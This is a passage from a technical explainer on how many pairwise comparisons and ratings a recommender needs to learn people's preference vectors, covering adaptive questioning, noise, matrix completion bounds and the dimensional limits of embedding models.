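Few comparisons remain open because the region shrinks quickly. Suppose t films are in order. The hyperplane for a new comparison has d − 1 dimensions, and the existing hyperplanes cut it into about (t²/2)^(d−1) / (d−1)! pieces, one for each cell it crosses. Dividing by the total number of cells gives the share that the new hyperplane crosses, about 2d/t². If all rankings are equally likely, this is also the chance that the comparison is open, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 films in order and d = 50, the chance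 is about one in a million. The next film could be compared with any of those 10,000, so it adds about 0.01 open comparisons on average. By this estimate, all the films from the ten-thousandth to the twenty-millionth need about 760 answers in total.

Adding up these chances gives an average of order d log n questions. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so the paper also reports simulations. Each run placed 100 items and one person at random in a cube, with 25 runs for each of 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 dimensions. The number of questions never exceeded twice the minimum. If the same were true of the running example, Ana would answer between 2,160 and 4,320 questions, but the simulations used only 100 items and her example has 20 million.

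The guarantee covers only the average number of questions. Even in two dimensions, films placed along a parabola can create a cell with n − 1 sides. To confirm that a person is inside it, the service must ask about every side, which takes 19,999,999 questions in the running example. The average also depends on how people are distributed. If some rankings are up to c times as likely as they would be under an even spread, the guaranteed average rises by a factor of c, which could be large if many people share similar tastes. In the simulations, people were spread evenly over the cube rather than over the rankings, and the method still performed well, so the result doesn't seem to depend closely on an even spread over the rankings.

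### Random questions and approximate rankings

Randomly chosen pairs are very unlikely to determine the exact ranking unless they include nearly all the pairs. Each cell has at least d sides, and each side corresponds to a comparison between two films adjacent in the ranking. If the service doesn't ask about one of these pairs, it can't tell which of the two films comes first. The chance that a random selection includes all the necessary pairs is at most about the share of pairs the service asks about, raised to the power d. With d = 50, asking about half of the 200 trillion pairs gives a chance of at most about one in a quadrillion. For an even chance, the service would have to ask about at least 98.6 percent of them.

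An approximate ranking takes far fewer answers than an exact one. Suppose the service has correctly ordered a random sample of 1,000 films, which takes at least 730 answers. About 2d/t², or 0.01 percent, of the remaining comparisons are then undetermined. Any ranking that fits Ana's answers can be wrong only about those, so it agrees with hers on about 99.99 percent of pairs. An exact ranking needs at least 1,400 more answers to settle the last 0.01 percent. But in a catalogue of 20 million films, an error of 0.01 percent can move each film by up to 2,000 places on average, so the approximate ranking's top ten may include few of Ana's ten favourite films.

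Random pairs can also produce an approximate ranking, but they require more answers. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that with error-free answers, the number needed is of order d divided by the acceptable share of wrong predictions. Ignoring constants, a 1 percent error rate takes about 5,000 answers and a 0.01 percent error rate takes about 500,000.

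Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, measure how precisely the answers locate the person instead of how well they order the films. They assume that the person lies within a ball of known radius. If the service writes its list of questions in advance, then however well it chooses them, it needs at least (2/e) × d × (radius / precision) answers to guarantee a given precision for everyone. Random pairs come within a logarithmic factor of this limit if the films are suitably spread out. If the films are too close together, all the boundaries pass near the centre, and if they are too far apart, many boundaries miss the ball. When each question can depend on the earlier answers, the same argument about volumes gives a much lower minimum, d × log₂(2 × radius / precision). For d = 50, the two minimums are:

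| Precision, as a share of the radius | Questions fixed in advance | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 368 | 216 |
| 1/100 | 3,679 | 382 |
| 1/1,000 | 36,788 | 548 |

Adaptive questions save few answers at low precision. Each further digit of precision adds 166 answers when the questions are adaptive, but multiplies the total by ten when the list is fixed.

Ge and colleagues describe an adaptive method in which the number of questions grows at nearly this rate. They assume that the entries of the person's vector are non-negative and add up to 1, and they halve the range of possible values along one dimension at a time. Locating a 50-entry vector to within 0.01 takes about nine questions for each of 49 dimensions, or 441 in total. However, each question needs two films whose vectors differ in the right direction, and a real catalogue may not contain them. Even with 200 trillion pairs,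 some directions in 50 dimensions will be more than 30 degrees away from every pair's difference, however evenly the differences are spread. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a paper on combining the preferences of many voters, also assumes that suitable pairs exist for every direction. The assumption matters less there because the paper uses it to prove limits on what voters' answers can reveal, and those limits still hold when only real pairs are available.

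Poorly chosen pairs may reveal nothing. If one film in each pair has more of every trait and Ana likes every trait, her answers are predictable and don't show which traits matter most to her. Ge and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover a person's vector from pairs it did not choose. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a question-design framework that rules out such pairs and favours pairs for which both answers are about equally likely.

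Finding only Ana's favourite film could take far fewer answers than producing a full ranking. With 20 million candidates, the counting argument gives a minimum of 25 answers, but the available comparisons may not divide the candidates evenly enough to reach it. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) proposes a method for finding the best option without using vectors. The method updates the ranking after every answer, then asks about the first pair not yet compared on a list that starts with the current leader and runner-up. In simulations, this updating helped most when there were many options and few questions.

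### When some answers are wrong

Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer with probability p. If her errors are independent, the service can repeat each question R times and take the majority answer. Jamieson and Nowak show that the resulting ranking is entirely correct except with probability at most

2n log₂(n) × exp(−(1 − 2p)²R / 2).

If one answer in ten is wrong and the service accepts a 5 percent risk of any mistake, R is about 75. The 2,160 questions then require 162,000 answers. In general, the number of answers grows as d log² n, with one factor of log n from the ranking and the other from the repetitions.

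The calculation assumes that p is the same for every pair, but under the Bradley–Terry model, p is nearer to one half the closer the two films' scores are. A catalogue of 20 million films contains many near-ties, and an exact ranking has to resolve all of them. Ge and colleagues prove that with Bradley–Terry errors, no method can efficiently predict a person's true preferences for every possible distribution of pairs, because some distributions consist almost entirely of near-ties. Efficient learning is possible if near-ties are rare enough.

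Repeating a question also doesn't help if Ana gives the same wrong answer each time. To handle these persistent errors, Jamieson and Nowak infer the order of two films, A and B, from comparisons with other films. The service picks R films that might rank between A and B and asks Ana to compare each one with both. If she prefers A to one of these films, E, and E to B, that counts as a vote for A, and the reverse order counts as a vote for B. Films that don't rank between A and B add nothing on average. If A and B are so close that fewer than R films might rank between them, the service leaves one of the two out of the ranking for the time being.

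This method also takes of order d log² n answers, and the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs is of order d log(n)/n. Both figures grow as 1/(1 − 2p)². The proof requires at least a third of the witnesses to rank between the two films. This holds at first if all rankings are equally likely, but it may fail once the service has skipped a film. The paper still recommends running the method to the end, on the grounds that an early skip is unlikely to matter much.

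They tested it on 100 sonar sounds whose similarity people had judged. Each sound in turn took the place of the person, and the method ranked the other 99 by similarity to it. The sounds' positions came from a two- or three-dimensional embedding fitted to the same judgements.

| | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs asked | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Share of pairs wrong, fitted embedding | 0.23 | 0.21 |
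| Share of pairs wrong, method's ranking | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The paper concludes that the method does almost as well as could be hoped, since most of its error is already present in the embedding. A random ranking would get half of the pairs wrong, so an error of 0.31 is still high, and asking more questions could remove only about a quarter of it. The method also asked many questions. In two dimensions it asked about 700 of the 4,851 pairs, while the minimum with error-free answers is about 24. Most of the difference comes from the witnesses, because the paper sets R to 15 and each witness takes two questions.

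### Choosing the most informative question

Jamieson and Nowak's method rules out a region completely after an answer or a vote, so it can't recover if the decision was wrong. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, instead keep a probability for every possible location of the person. Each answer raises the probability of locations that make it likely and lowers the others, but it rules none of them out. The next question is the one with the highest expected information gain:

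information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the person's location were known.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in one of two places. If she would choose film A over film B with probability 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in the other, her answer gives 0.53 bits of information about where she is. Her choice between two nearly identical films is just as hard to predict, but it gives almost no information because she would be undecided in either place. The best questions are ones whose answers the service can't predict but Ana can give easily.

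Calculating this gain for many pairs is slow, so Canal and colleagues developed two shortcuts. One looks for a pair that Ana is equally likely to answer either way and whose boundary cuts across the direction in which her location is most uncertain. The other is faster and looks for a pair whose boundary passes through her average estimated location. Neither can examine all 200 trillion pairs, but the service can apply either one to a random sample before each question.

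Canal and colleagues tested these methods on 10,000 foods in a four-dimensional embedding built from 958,479 similarity judgements. They simulated people at random locations and asked each one 80 questions. Both shortcuts performed about as well as the full calculation and clearly better than random pairs. Random pairs did better than the older adaptive methods of Jamieson and Nowak and of Massimino and Davenport, because the random-pair version also used probabilities to estimate the person's location, which allowed for wrong answers. Allowing for wrong answers therefore mattered more than choosing questions adaptively. Jamieson and Nowak designed their method to produce rankings, so Canal and colleagues had to add a way to estimate a location. The shortcuts still ranked random sets of 15 foods more accurately than that method did. The order of the methods stayed the same when the simulated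 errors followed a different formula from the one built into the methods. No real people answered the questions, and Canal and colleagues treated the food vectors as correct.

Canal and colleagues also prove that no method can reduce the average squared error faster than 2^(−2i/d), where i is the number of answers. In 50 dimensions, halving the typical distance from the true location therefore takes at least about 50 more answers. When answers are error-free and the service can construct any pair, their first shortcut shrinks the volume of the region where Ana probably lies as fast as any method can, up to a constant factor. A small volume doesn't guarantee a small squared error, though, because the region can be long in one direction.

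With noisy answers, progress is much slower. Slides for Stanford's textbook explain why through Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison contributes

p(1 − p) x xᵀ,

where p is the probability that Ana chooses the first film and x is the difference between the two film vectors. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.05 when p is 0.95. Film vectors have limited length, so each answer adds only a limited amount of information, however well the service chooses the question. The squared error can't keep falling faster than in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of answers. In the long run, good questions therefore reduce the number of answers by a constant factor, and the exponential savings in the table above apply only while answers are nearly free of error. The slides put the saving at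 up to 80 percent, without naming an experiment that found it.

Standard regression reaches the 1/m rate without adaptive questions. The service chooses the vector u that makes Ana's m answers most likely. Over the pairs she has answered, the average squared error in the predicted score gaps is of order d/m. With d = 50 and constants ignored, the typical error in a score gap is 0.32 after 500 answers and 0.1 after 5,000. A gap of 1 means that Ana chooses the higher-scoring film 73 percent of the time. Estimating u itself also requires pairs that cover every direction in the space.

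Ge and colleagues point out that random errors can help. If Ana never makes mistakes, her answer shows which film she prefers but not by how much. If she chooses A over B 88 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a gap of 2. That estimate is accurate only to the extent that the formula describes her errors correctly.

### Preferences that depend on few features

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that the service needs fewer answers if most entries of a person's vector are zero. When only s of the d entries are nonzero, the best possible squared error falls from order d/m to order (s/m) log(d/s), even if the service doesn't know in advance which ones. If five of Ana's 50 entries are nonzero, the error scales as 11.5/m instead of 50/m, so she needs roughly a quarter as many answers for the same error.

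Trying every set of five entries would mean fitting 2.1 million models, and the number quickly becomes unmanageable in higher dimensions. It is more practical to add a penalty β(|u₁| + |u₂| + … + |u_d|) to the regression, which sets many entries to exactly zero. β should shrink in proportion to 1/√m. This estimator comes close to the best possible rate if the features in the pairs aren't too strongly correlated. Without that condition, the squared error is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√m.

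Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on models that predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3 percent when they trained only the last layer of a language model, which had 2,048 features, and by 0.9 percent when they trained the whole model. With only the last layer trained, the penalised model used about 4.5 percent of the features after 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent after 3,200. The number of features it used grew with the data, so the test shows that the penalty helps when data are scarce but doesn't establish that people's preferences depend on only a few features.

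The sparsity assumption is also harder to justify when the film vectors are learned, because a rotation that leaves every prediction unchanged can turn a preference vector with five nonzero entries into one with 50. Whether Ana's preferences are sparse therefore depends on which rotation training happened to produce. The assumption makes more sense for features with a fixed meaning, such as a film's length, language or genre.

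## Theory: how much data it takes to learn the vectors

Before a service can locate Ana, it has to learn its film vectors from its other subscribers' ratings and choices. The amount of data it needs depends first on how many unknown numbers it has to estimate.

### Counting the unknowns

If the scores of m people for n films form a table of rank d, the table has

d(m + n − d)

free numbers. The vectors contain d(m + n) numbers, but d² of these are redundant because any invertible d × d matrix can transform the vectors without changing a single score. For 100 million people, 20 million films and 50 dimensions, that leaves about 6 billion free numbers. The full table has 2 × 10¹⁵ cells, or about 330,000 for every free number.

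Each exact score gives the service one equation. If there are fewer equations than free numbers, infinitely many tables of the same rank can agree with every known score, whichever cells the service knows (Candès and Tao, 2009, *The Power of Convex Relaxation*).

If 6 billion scores are divided equally among the subscribers, each supplies 60. Fifty of these go toward the subscriber's own vector, and the other ten go toward the billion numbers in the film vectors. With only a million subscribers, each would have to supply 1,050 scores, because the film vectors contain a billion numbers regardless of how many subscribers there are. Adding subscribers reduces each one's share of that billion, but each must still supply at least 50 scores for their own vector.

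The same count helps explain Salako's results on MovieLens 32M, where the error on held-out ratings was lowest with 10 dimensions. He trained on about 25.6 million ratings. Not counting the offsets, his model has 2.9 million free numbers at 10 dimensions, 14.4 million at 50 and 28.8 million at 100. That is about nine ratings per free number at 10 dimensions, fewer than two at 50 and fewer than one at 100.

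### Filling in a table from random entries

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee that only one table fits them, or that a computer can find that table. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) gave the first proof that a practical method can recover a low-rank table exactly from a small random sample of its cells.

Any table of rank d is a sum of d simpler tables. Each is the product of a pattern across people, a pattern across films and a strength, called a singular value. Searching directly for the lowest-rank table that fits the known entries is impractical at any realistic size, so Candès and Recht instead look for the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Standard optimisation methods can find this table. The penalty in matrix factorisation works in a similar way, because the smallest value of ½(Σ‖u‖² + Σ‖v‖²)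 among all vectors that reproduce a table equals the table's nuclear norm.

Let N be the larger of m and n. For typical tables of rank d, the method recovers every cell without error, with probability very close to 1, if the number of random entries is at least

C N^(6/5) d log N,

where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. This holds for ranks up to N^(1/5). For higher ranks the exponent rises to 5/4. With 100 million people the limit is a rank of about 40, so the running example needs the larger exponent. If C were 1, it would take 9.2 trillion scores. That is only 0.5 percent of the table, but it is 92,000 scores per person.

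Candès and Tao reduced the requirement to order N d log⁶ N, under a somewhat stronger assumption about the table. This is a great improvement for large enough tables, because it exceeds the count of free numbers only by logarithmic factors. But log⁶ N is 39 million when N is 100 million, so with a constant of 1 the formula gives about a hundred times more scores than the table has cells. These theorems show how the data requirement grows with the size of the table, but not how many ratings a particular service needs to collect.

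When entries are placed at random, the number needed includes at least one logarithmic factor. Every person and every film needs at least one entry, because the table gives no information about a blank row or column. If 100 million entries are spread at random over 100 million people, about 37 percent of the people get none. Covering everyone takes roughly N ln N entries, or 1.8 billion, just as a collector of picture cards has to buy many duplicates before finding the last missing card. Candès and Tao therefore put the minimum for random entries at order N d log N, whatever method the service uses.

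Low rank and random entries are still not enough. Candès and Recht give the example of a table with a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 1, but someone who sees a random 90 percent of the cells will miss the 1 one time in ten and will have no reason to suspect that it exists. The theorems exclude such tables by assuming incoherence, which means that no single person or film dominates any of the d dimensions. One way to define it uses a film's leverage,

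vᵀ (Σ v vᵀ)⁻¹ v,

where the sum covers all films. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all films add up to d. The coherence is the largest leverage divided by the average, and the same definition applies to people. It is 1 if every film has the same leverage. If one dimension matters for only a single film, the coherence is n/d, or 400,000 in the running example.

Niche genres raise the coherence. Suppose one of the 50 dimensions describes differences among 1,000 opera recordings and is zero for every other film. Those recordings have a total leverage of at least 1, so they average at least 0.001, which is 400 times the average for the whole catalogue. The number of entries that Candès and Recht require grows at least in proportion to the coherence, which makes sense because only ratings of those 1,000 recordings can show a person's position on the opera dimension.

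### Rarely watched films

Candès and Recht's point about blank columns extends to films with only a few ratings. Suppose d = 2 and only Ana, whose vector is (1, 1), has rated a certain film, giving it a 2. Any film vector whose entries add up to 2 fits her score, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). These three vectors predict scores of 8, 4 and 0 for Ben, whose vector is (4, 0). A score from Ben would therefore determine the film's vector.

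In 50 dimensions, determining a film's vector takes at least 50 scores, even if the scores are exact and the service already knows every rater's vector. Thirty scores leave 20 dimensions undetermined. The raters' tastes must also differ enough, since 200 ratings from people who all like the same things may determine only a few dimensions. A penalty on large entries still produces an answer, which in Ana's case would be (1, 1) or a slightly shorter vector. Using the penalty amounts to assuming that the film has none of the qualities that its few raters' scores could not reveal.

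Real ratings are noisy, so 50 are not enough to locate a film accurately. The calculation is the same as for locating a person, with people and films swapped. If each rating has a random error of about 0.8 stars, the typical error in the film's predicted ratings after k ratings, without a penalty, is roughly 0.8 × √(50/k) stars. That is 0.8 stars after 50 ratings, 0.57 after 100 and 0.25 after 500.

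Six billion ratings average 300 per film, but many films may have far fewer. Suppose 5 million popular films get 95 percent of the ratings and the other 15 million share the rest equally. Each of those 15 million then has 20 ratings, so ratings alone cannot determine the vectors for three-quarters of the catalogue. If people keep watching the same mix of films, raising the 20 to 50 takes another 9 billion ratings. If the service instead asks suitable people about the less popular films directly, it needs 450 million more ratings, fewer than five per subscriber. The service can also use fewer dimensions for these films, or start from vectors predicted from their descriptions, as it does for new films.

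### From scores to choices

Most records contain choices, not scores. In *Revealed Preference at Scale* (2015), Kallus and Udell analyse data in which each record shows a set of items that a firm offered to a customer and the one item that the customer picked. They assume that the table of scores has low rank and that people choose by the softmax formula, applied only to the items on offer. Their method finds the table that makes the recorded choices most likely, with a penalty on its nuclear norm. The number of choices needed for a given accuracy is of order

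K³ d (m + n) log(m + n),

where K is the size of the largest set on offer. It grows with the number of people plus the number of films, not with their product.

The factor K³ implies that the service would need 125 times as many picks if people chose from ten films instead of two. This increase is probably a by-product of the proof, since a pick from ten films should give the service more information than a pick from two. Negahban, Oh and colleagues found in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) that the number of records needed falls by a factor of k when people rank k items instead of comparing two.

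For noisy comparisons between two items, Negahban and colleagues show that on the order of d (m + n) log(m + n) answers suffice. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. If the table only approximately has rank d, their error bound has one term for the error in estimating the d strongest dimensions and another for the error from ignoring the rest. The bound grows exponentially with the largest score in the table, but in their simulations the error grew at most linearly.

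Some pairs may be compared more often than others, and some may never be compared. A shop, for example, wouldn't ask a customer to compare a car with a phone. Comparisons among cars can still help predict the customer's choice of phone, because both depend on the same user vector. But if nobody ever compares a horror film with a children's film, one can add ten points to all of Ana's horror scores without changing the probability of any recorded answer. The service can rank her horror films and her children's films separately, but it cannot tell how a film from one group ranks against a film from the other.

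The guarantee covers the average error in score gaps, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A model could therefore satisfy it while making large errors on films that people rarely compare.

Both guarantees apply to methods that treat the whole table as unknown. In the running example, the table would take up 8 million gigabytes at 4 bytes per cell, which is why services run gradient descent on the vectors instead. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025), in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, give the first guarantee for that approach with comparisons. If the starting vectors are close enough to the true ones, every step of gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed percentage, provided that the number of comparisons is at least

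10⁷ (μdκ/τ)² (m + n) log(8(m + n)/δ).

Here μ is a measure of coherence, κ is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, τ is at most 1 and depends on the formula that links scores to choices, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The theorem assumes that people and pairs are drawn uniformly at random and that answers are noiseless, meaning the service sees the exact probability that Ana would choose A over B, not just her choice. To estimate a probability of 73 percent to within about two points, the service would have to ask her the same question about 500 times and get an independent answer each time.

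The table below compares the results. The last column sets every unspecified or large constant to 1, so it shows how quickly the formulas grow, not which method needs the least data.

| Result | Data | Sufficient number, up to a constant | Per person in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | exact scores | N^(5/4) d log N | 92,000 |
| Candès and Tao | exact scores | N d log⁶ N | 2 billion |
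| Kallus and Udell | one pick from at most K films | K³ d (m + n) log(m + n) | 8,900 for K = 2 |
| Negahban and colleagues | noisy comparisons | d (m + n) log(m + n) | 1,100 |
| Sankagiri and colleagues | exact choice probabilities | d² (m + n) log(m + n) | 56,000 |

With its actual constant of ten million, the last formula would require more than 500 billion comparisons per person. The simulations by Sankagiri and colleagues needed far fewer. A constant of ¼ was enough for 200 people and 300 items, and ½ was enough for 2,000 people and 3,000 items, both with rank 3. The simulations also worked from poor starting points, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a later talk, *Learning Human Preferences From Clicks to Conversations* (2025), Sankagiri gives 50 comparisons per person for the larger case. Sorting 3,000 items without shared structure would take each person about 35,000 comparisons.

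Fifty comparisons from each of 2,000 people is about seven comparisons per free number. If that ratio also held in the running example, each person would need to make about 400 comparisons. If the requirement grows with d² and the logarithm, as in the theorem, each person would need closer to 15,000. A simulation at rank 3 can't show which estimate is more accurate at rank 50.

### Learning a shared sense of distance

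A service may already have a vector for every film, for example from descriptions, without knowing how much each entry matters to people. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, study how to learn this from comparisons. They use the ideal-point model but replace ordinary distance with

distance² = (v − u)ᵀ Q (v − u),

where Q is a symmetric d × d matrix that everyone shares. Q can give suspense more weight than comedy, and it can also make a difference in one trait matter more when the film differs in another. Each person still has an ideal point u.

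For films with vectors a and b, the gap between Ana's squared distances is

aᵀQa − bᵀQb + (a − b) · w, where w = −2Qu.

This is linear in the entries of Q and w, so counting equations again gives the number of answers needed. With 50 dimensions, Q has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 separate entries and w has 50. If each answer gives the exact gap, one person needs 1,325 answers to determine both. When K people share Q, each needs 50 + 1,275/K answers on average, which is 75.5 for 50 people and 51 for 1,275 people. There must be at least 1,326 films, and they must be varied enough. With noisy yes-or-no answers, the number per person is of order d + d²/K, apart from logarithmic factors. If only r independent combinations of the entries matter, the number per person falls to order r when enough people share Q.

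This is a much smaller task than learning all the film vectors, because the crowd's data only have to determine 1,275 shared numbers instead of a billion. It also helps with rarely watched films, because they already have vectors from their descriptions. But if the descriptions leave out something that people care about, no choice of Q can restore it.

Canal and colleagues tested the idea on colour preferences. Forty-eight people had judged every pair of 37 colours, in both orders. Each colour's vector had three entries (lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow) in a space designed so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. A learned, shared Q predicted held-out choices markedly better than ordinary distance in that space. It gave lightness by far the most weight, so colours that look equally different need not differ equally in appeal.

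Giving each person a separate Q worked better once people had answered many questions, while the shared Q was slightly better below 20 pairs per person. This suggests that people don't all weigh colour differences the same way, and that sharing Q adds some approximation error but reduces estimation error. With three dimensions, Q has only six entries, so sharing could save each person at most six answers in the exact case. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the much larger savings that the theory predicts in 50 dimensions.

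*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that, in general, a larger crowd can't make up for very short histories. If everyone answers d or fewer questions, nothing about Q can be learned from the answers, even with infinitely many people and exact answers. When any wrong Q is put into the equation above, each of Ana's answers becomes one equation for w, and 50 or fewer independent equations in 50 unknowns always have a solution. Some ideal point therefore makes the wrong Q fit her answers perfectly, and the same is true for everyone else. A fifty-first answer from each person changes this, because it adds an equation without adding an unknown.

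The result applies to almost any set of films, but not to films whose vectors fall into groups that each lie in a space of few dimensions. If each genre varies along only five directions, Ana's answers about one genre involve just five unknowns of her own, so a sixth answer gives information about Q within that genre. Wang and colleagues learn Q separately for each group and combine the pieces. A five-dimensional piece determines 15 of the 1,275 entries, so recovering all of Q takes at least 85 suitable groups. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

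A similar argument applies to learning film vectors from ratings, since a person with 50 or fewer ratings adds at least as many unknowns as equations. The argument places no restrictions on each person's vector, however. Short histories become useful if the service assumes that people are random draws from one population. Over the people who scored both films i and j, the average product of the two scores is vᵢᵀ C vⱼ, where C is the average of u uᵀ. This average gives information about the film vectors even if each person scored only two films, but it can be misleading if the people who scored both films differ from the rest of the population.

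### Assumptions that real records break

Nearly all these results assume that the service sees a random selection of the table's cells. In reality, people choose what to watch and the service chooses what to show them. Even Negahban and colleagues' more flexible model draws the pair of items independently of the person, whereas a horror fan is much more likely to have an opinion about two horror films. Kallus and Udell acknowledge this limitation and suggest treating their result either as a guide to designing experiments with random offers or as a theoretical reason to try the method on ordinary data, where similar methods have often worked. Experiments on recorded data are needed to measure how far non-random ratings distort the results. Kallus and Udell's method also requires a record of which items each customer was offered, which a viewing history alone doesn't contain.

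The data are also less exact than the theorems for exact scores require. Rounding to half-star steps can by itself move a rating a quarter of a star from the underlying score. Repeating questions doesn't always average out the errors in choices either. Sankagiri uses the example of judging which of two people is older to show how answers depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Answers are consistent when related questions are asked back to back, but less so when time passes between them. The other options on offer can also affect the answer. The effect of time complicates his proposal that a service should ask people to compare the film they have just watched with one they saw earlier, because some of the inconsistency would come from fading memory.

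The theorems also assume that the table stays fixed while the data are collected, although tastes change and catalogues grow. At the upload rate YouTube reported in 2025, collecting 50 ratings for each new video would take a billion ratings a day.

Sankagiri also says that no recommendation data set exists in which users compare items directly. Researchers have instead inferred comparisons from ratings, for example by assuming that a person prefers a film they gave five stars to one they gave three. Models trained on these comparisons predicted about as well as models trained on the ratings, but this doesn't show how many answers a service would need if it asked people to compare films directly.

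## Theory: which preferences a low-dimensional model cannot express

Even with unlimited data and the best possible film vectors, a 50-dimensional model can't produce every ranking of 20 million films. The resulting error is called approximation error, and it is smaller when people's real tastes are closer to rankings the model can produce.

### Tastes that form a cycle

In the ideal-point model, a film that lies between two others is never anyone's least favourite of the three. Suppose films A, B and C lie on a line (d = 1) in that order. Anyone to the left of B is further from C than from B, and anyone to the right of B is further from A, so B never comes last. Now consider three people with these rankings:

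| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

When three viewers each rank a different one of three films last, a one-dimensional model gets at least one ranking wrong, because the film in the middle of the line can't be ranked last. A two-dimensional model can represent all six orders by placing the films at the corners of a triangle.

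Longer cycles need more dimensions. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) builds on a 2007 result by Bogomolnaia and Laslier. If k people rank k films in the same circular order but each starts one film further along, no ideal-point model with fewer than k − 1 dimensions can represent all k rankings. A 50-dimensional ideal-point model therefore cannot represent such a cycle of 52 people and 52 films.

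The reason is similar to the one for three films. For any 52 films in 50 dimensions, there are weights, not all zero, that add up to zero and make the weighted sum of squared distances to the films the same from every ideal point. For three evenly spaced films on a line, the weights are 1, −2 and 1. In a cycle, one person's ranking always requires this sum to be positive and another's requires it to be negative, so the same model can't fit both.

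Bogomolnaia and Laslier also showed that any set of rankings can be represented with almost exactly as many dimensions as there are people or films, whichever is fewer. For 100 million people and 20 million films, that is 19,999,999 dimensions. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, prove that inner-product models also need at least n − 1 dimensions to produce every ranking of n items.

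A film service can represent the preferences of 50 subscribers in 50 dimensions, whatever their tastes, by giving each subscriber their own coordinate and storing that subscriber's score for each film in the film's vector. With 100 million subscribers, many must share each coordinate, so 50 dimensions are enough only if their tastes have something in common.

### Random rankings

To check whether cycles are rare, Thorburn and colleagues ask how often they appear when everyone ranks the films at random. Suppose ten people rank 30 films, and we split the films into ten groups of three. Within any one group, there is a 57 percent chance that the ten people's rankings include all three that form a given cycle. There is a 99.98 percent chance that at least one of the ten groups contains its cycle, so almost no such set of random rankings fits on a line.

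This calculation gives no useful answer for 50 dimensions. The smallest cycle that rules out a fit has 52 films, and the chance that a random person has any particular ranking of 52 films is about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷. Even a group of 100 million people would almost certainly not include a given cycle. Other patterns may still rule out a fit, but nobody knows a complete list of them, and no known method can efficiently check in general whether a given set of rankings fits in d dimensions.

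Thorburn and colleagues also bound the error. They imagine a service that has fitted the best possible model to its existing users when a new person with a random ranking arrives. The service picks the closest ranking its model can represent, and the error is the share of film pairs that this ranking puts in the wrong order. In some cases the average error is at least 7 percent. The proof requires the existing users to have at least as many different rankings as the model can represent, which may be true in an election with few candidates. The running example doesn't meet this requirement, because the model can represent about 2^2,160 rankings, far more than there are people.

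For the running example, a direct count gives a much larger error. Two random rankings of 20 million films disagree on about half of the pairs, and almost never on fewer than 49.9 percent. Even the closest of 2^2,160 rankings would therefore typically be wrong about at least 49 percent of pairs. If Ana's taste were a random ranking, a 50-dimensional model with complete data on her preferences would predict them little better than chance.

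Real tastes are clearly not random. Khrylchenko and colleagues' best inner-product model placed 46 percent of people's next-day listening in its top 1,000 songs, compared with the 0.05 percent expected if tastes were random. Popularity and repeat listening may account for part of the difference, but random rankings wouldn't have those regularities either. Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that some rankings are more common than others in practice and that they don't know how this would change their bounds.

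Real tastes may not fit the ideal-point model. Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis by Henry and Mourifié suggesting that the model is inconsistent with real voting data. Other researchers they cite think that adding up the differences along each dimension would describe preferences better than straight-line distance. Thorburn and colleagues add that a recommender may only need to order a person's favourite items correctly, which could be possible even when the full ranking doesn't fit the model.

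### The dimension needed for every top-k set

Ana will never look at most of the catalogue, so she needs the model to put the right ten or hundred films at the top. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many dimensions a model needs if any set of k items might be the right one. The paper is about text search, with queries in place of people and documents in place of films.

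All vectors have length 1. For every set S of k films, there must be a user vector u_S that scores each film in S at least 2γ higher than every film outside it. The margin γ leaves room for error. With a gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), which Weller and colleagues describe as roughly standard in practice, small changes from compression or noisy data don't alter the top-k set.

The proof shows that different sets need user vectors that are far apart:

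1. Take two different sets, S and T. Choose a film i that is only in S and a film j that is only in T.
2. The vector u_S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and u_T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding the two conditions gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. The distance between u_S and u_T is therefore at least 2γ.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every user vector. The balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
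5. In d dimensions, the large ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so it has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small balls.

There is one small ball for each of the (n choose k) possible sets. Taking logarithms gives

d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

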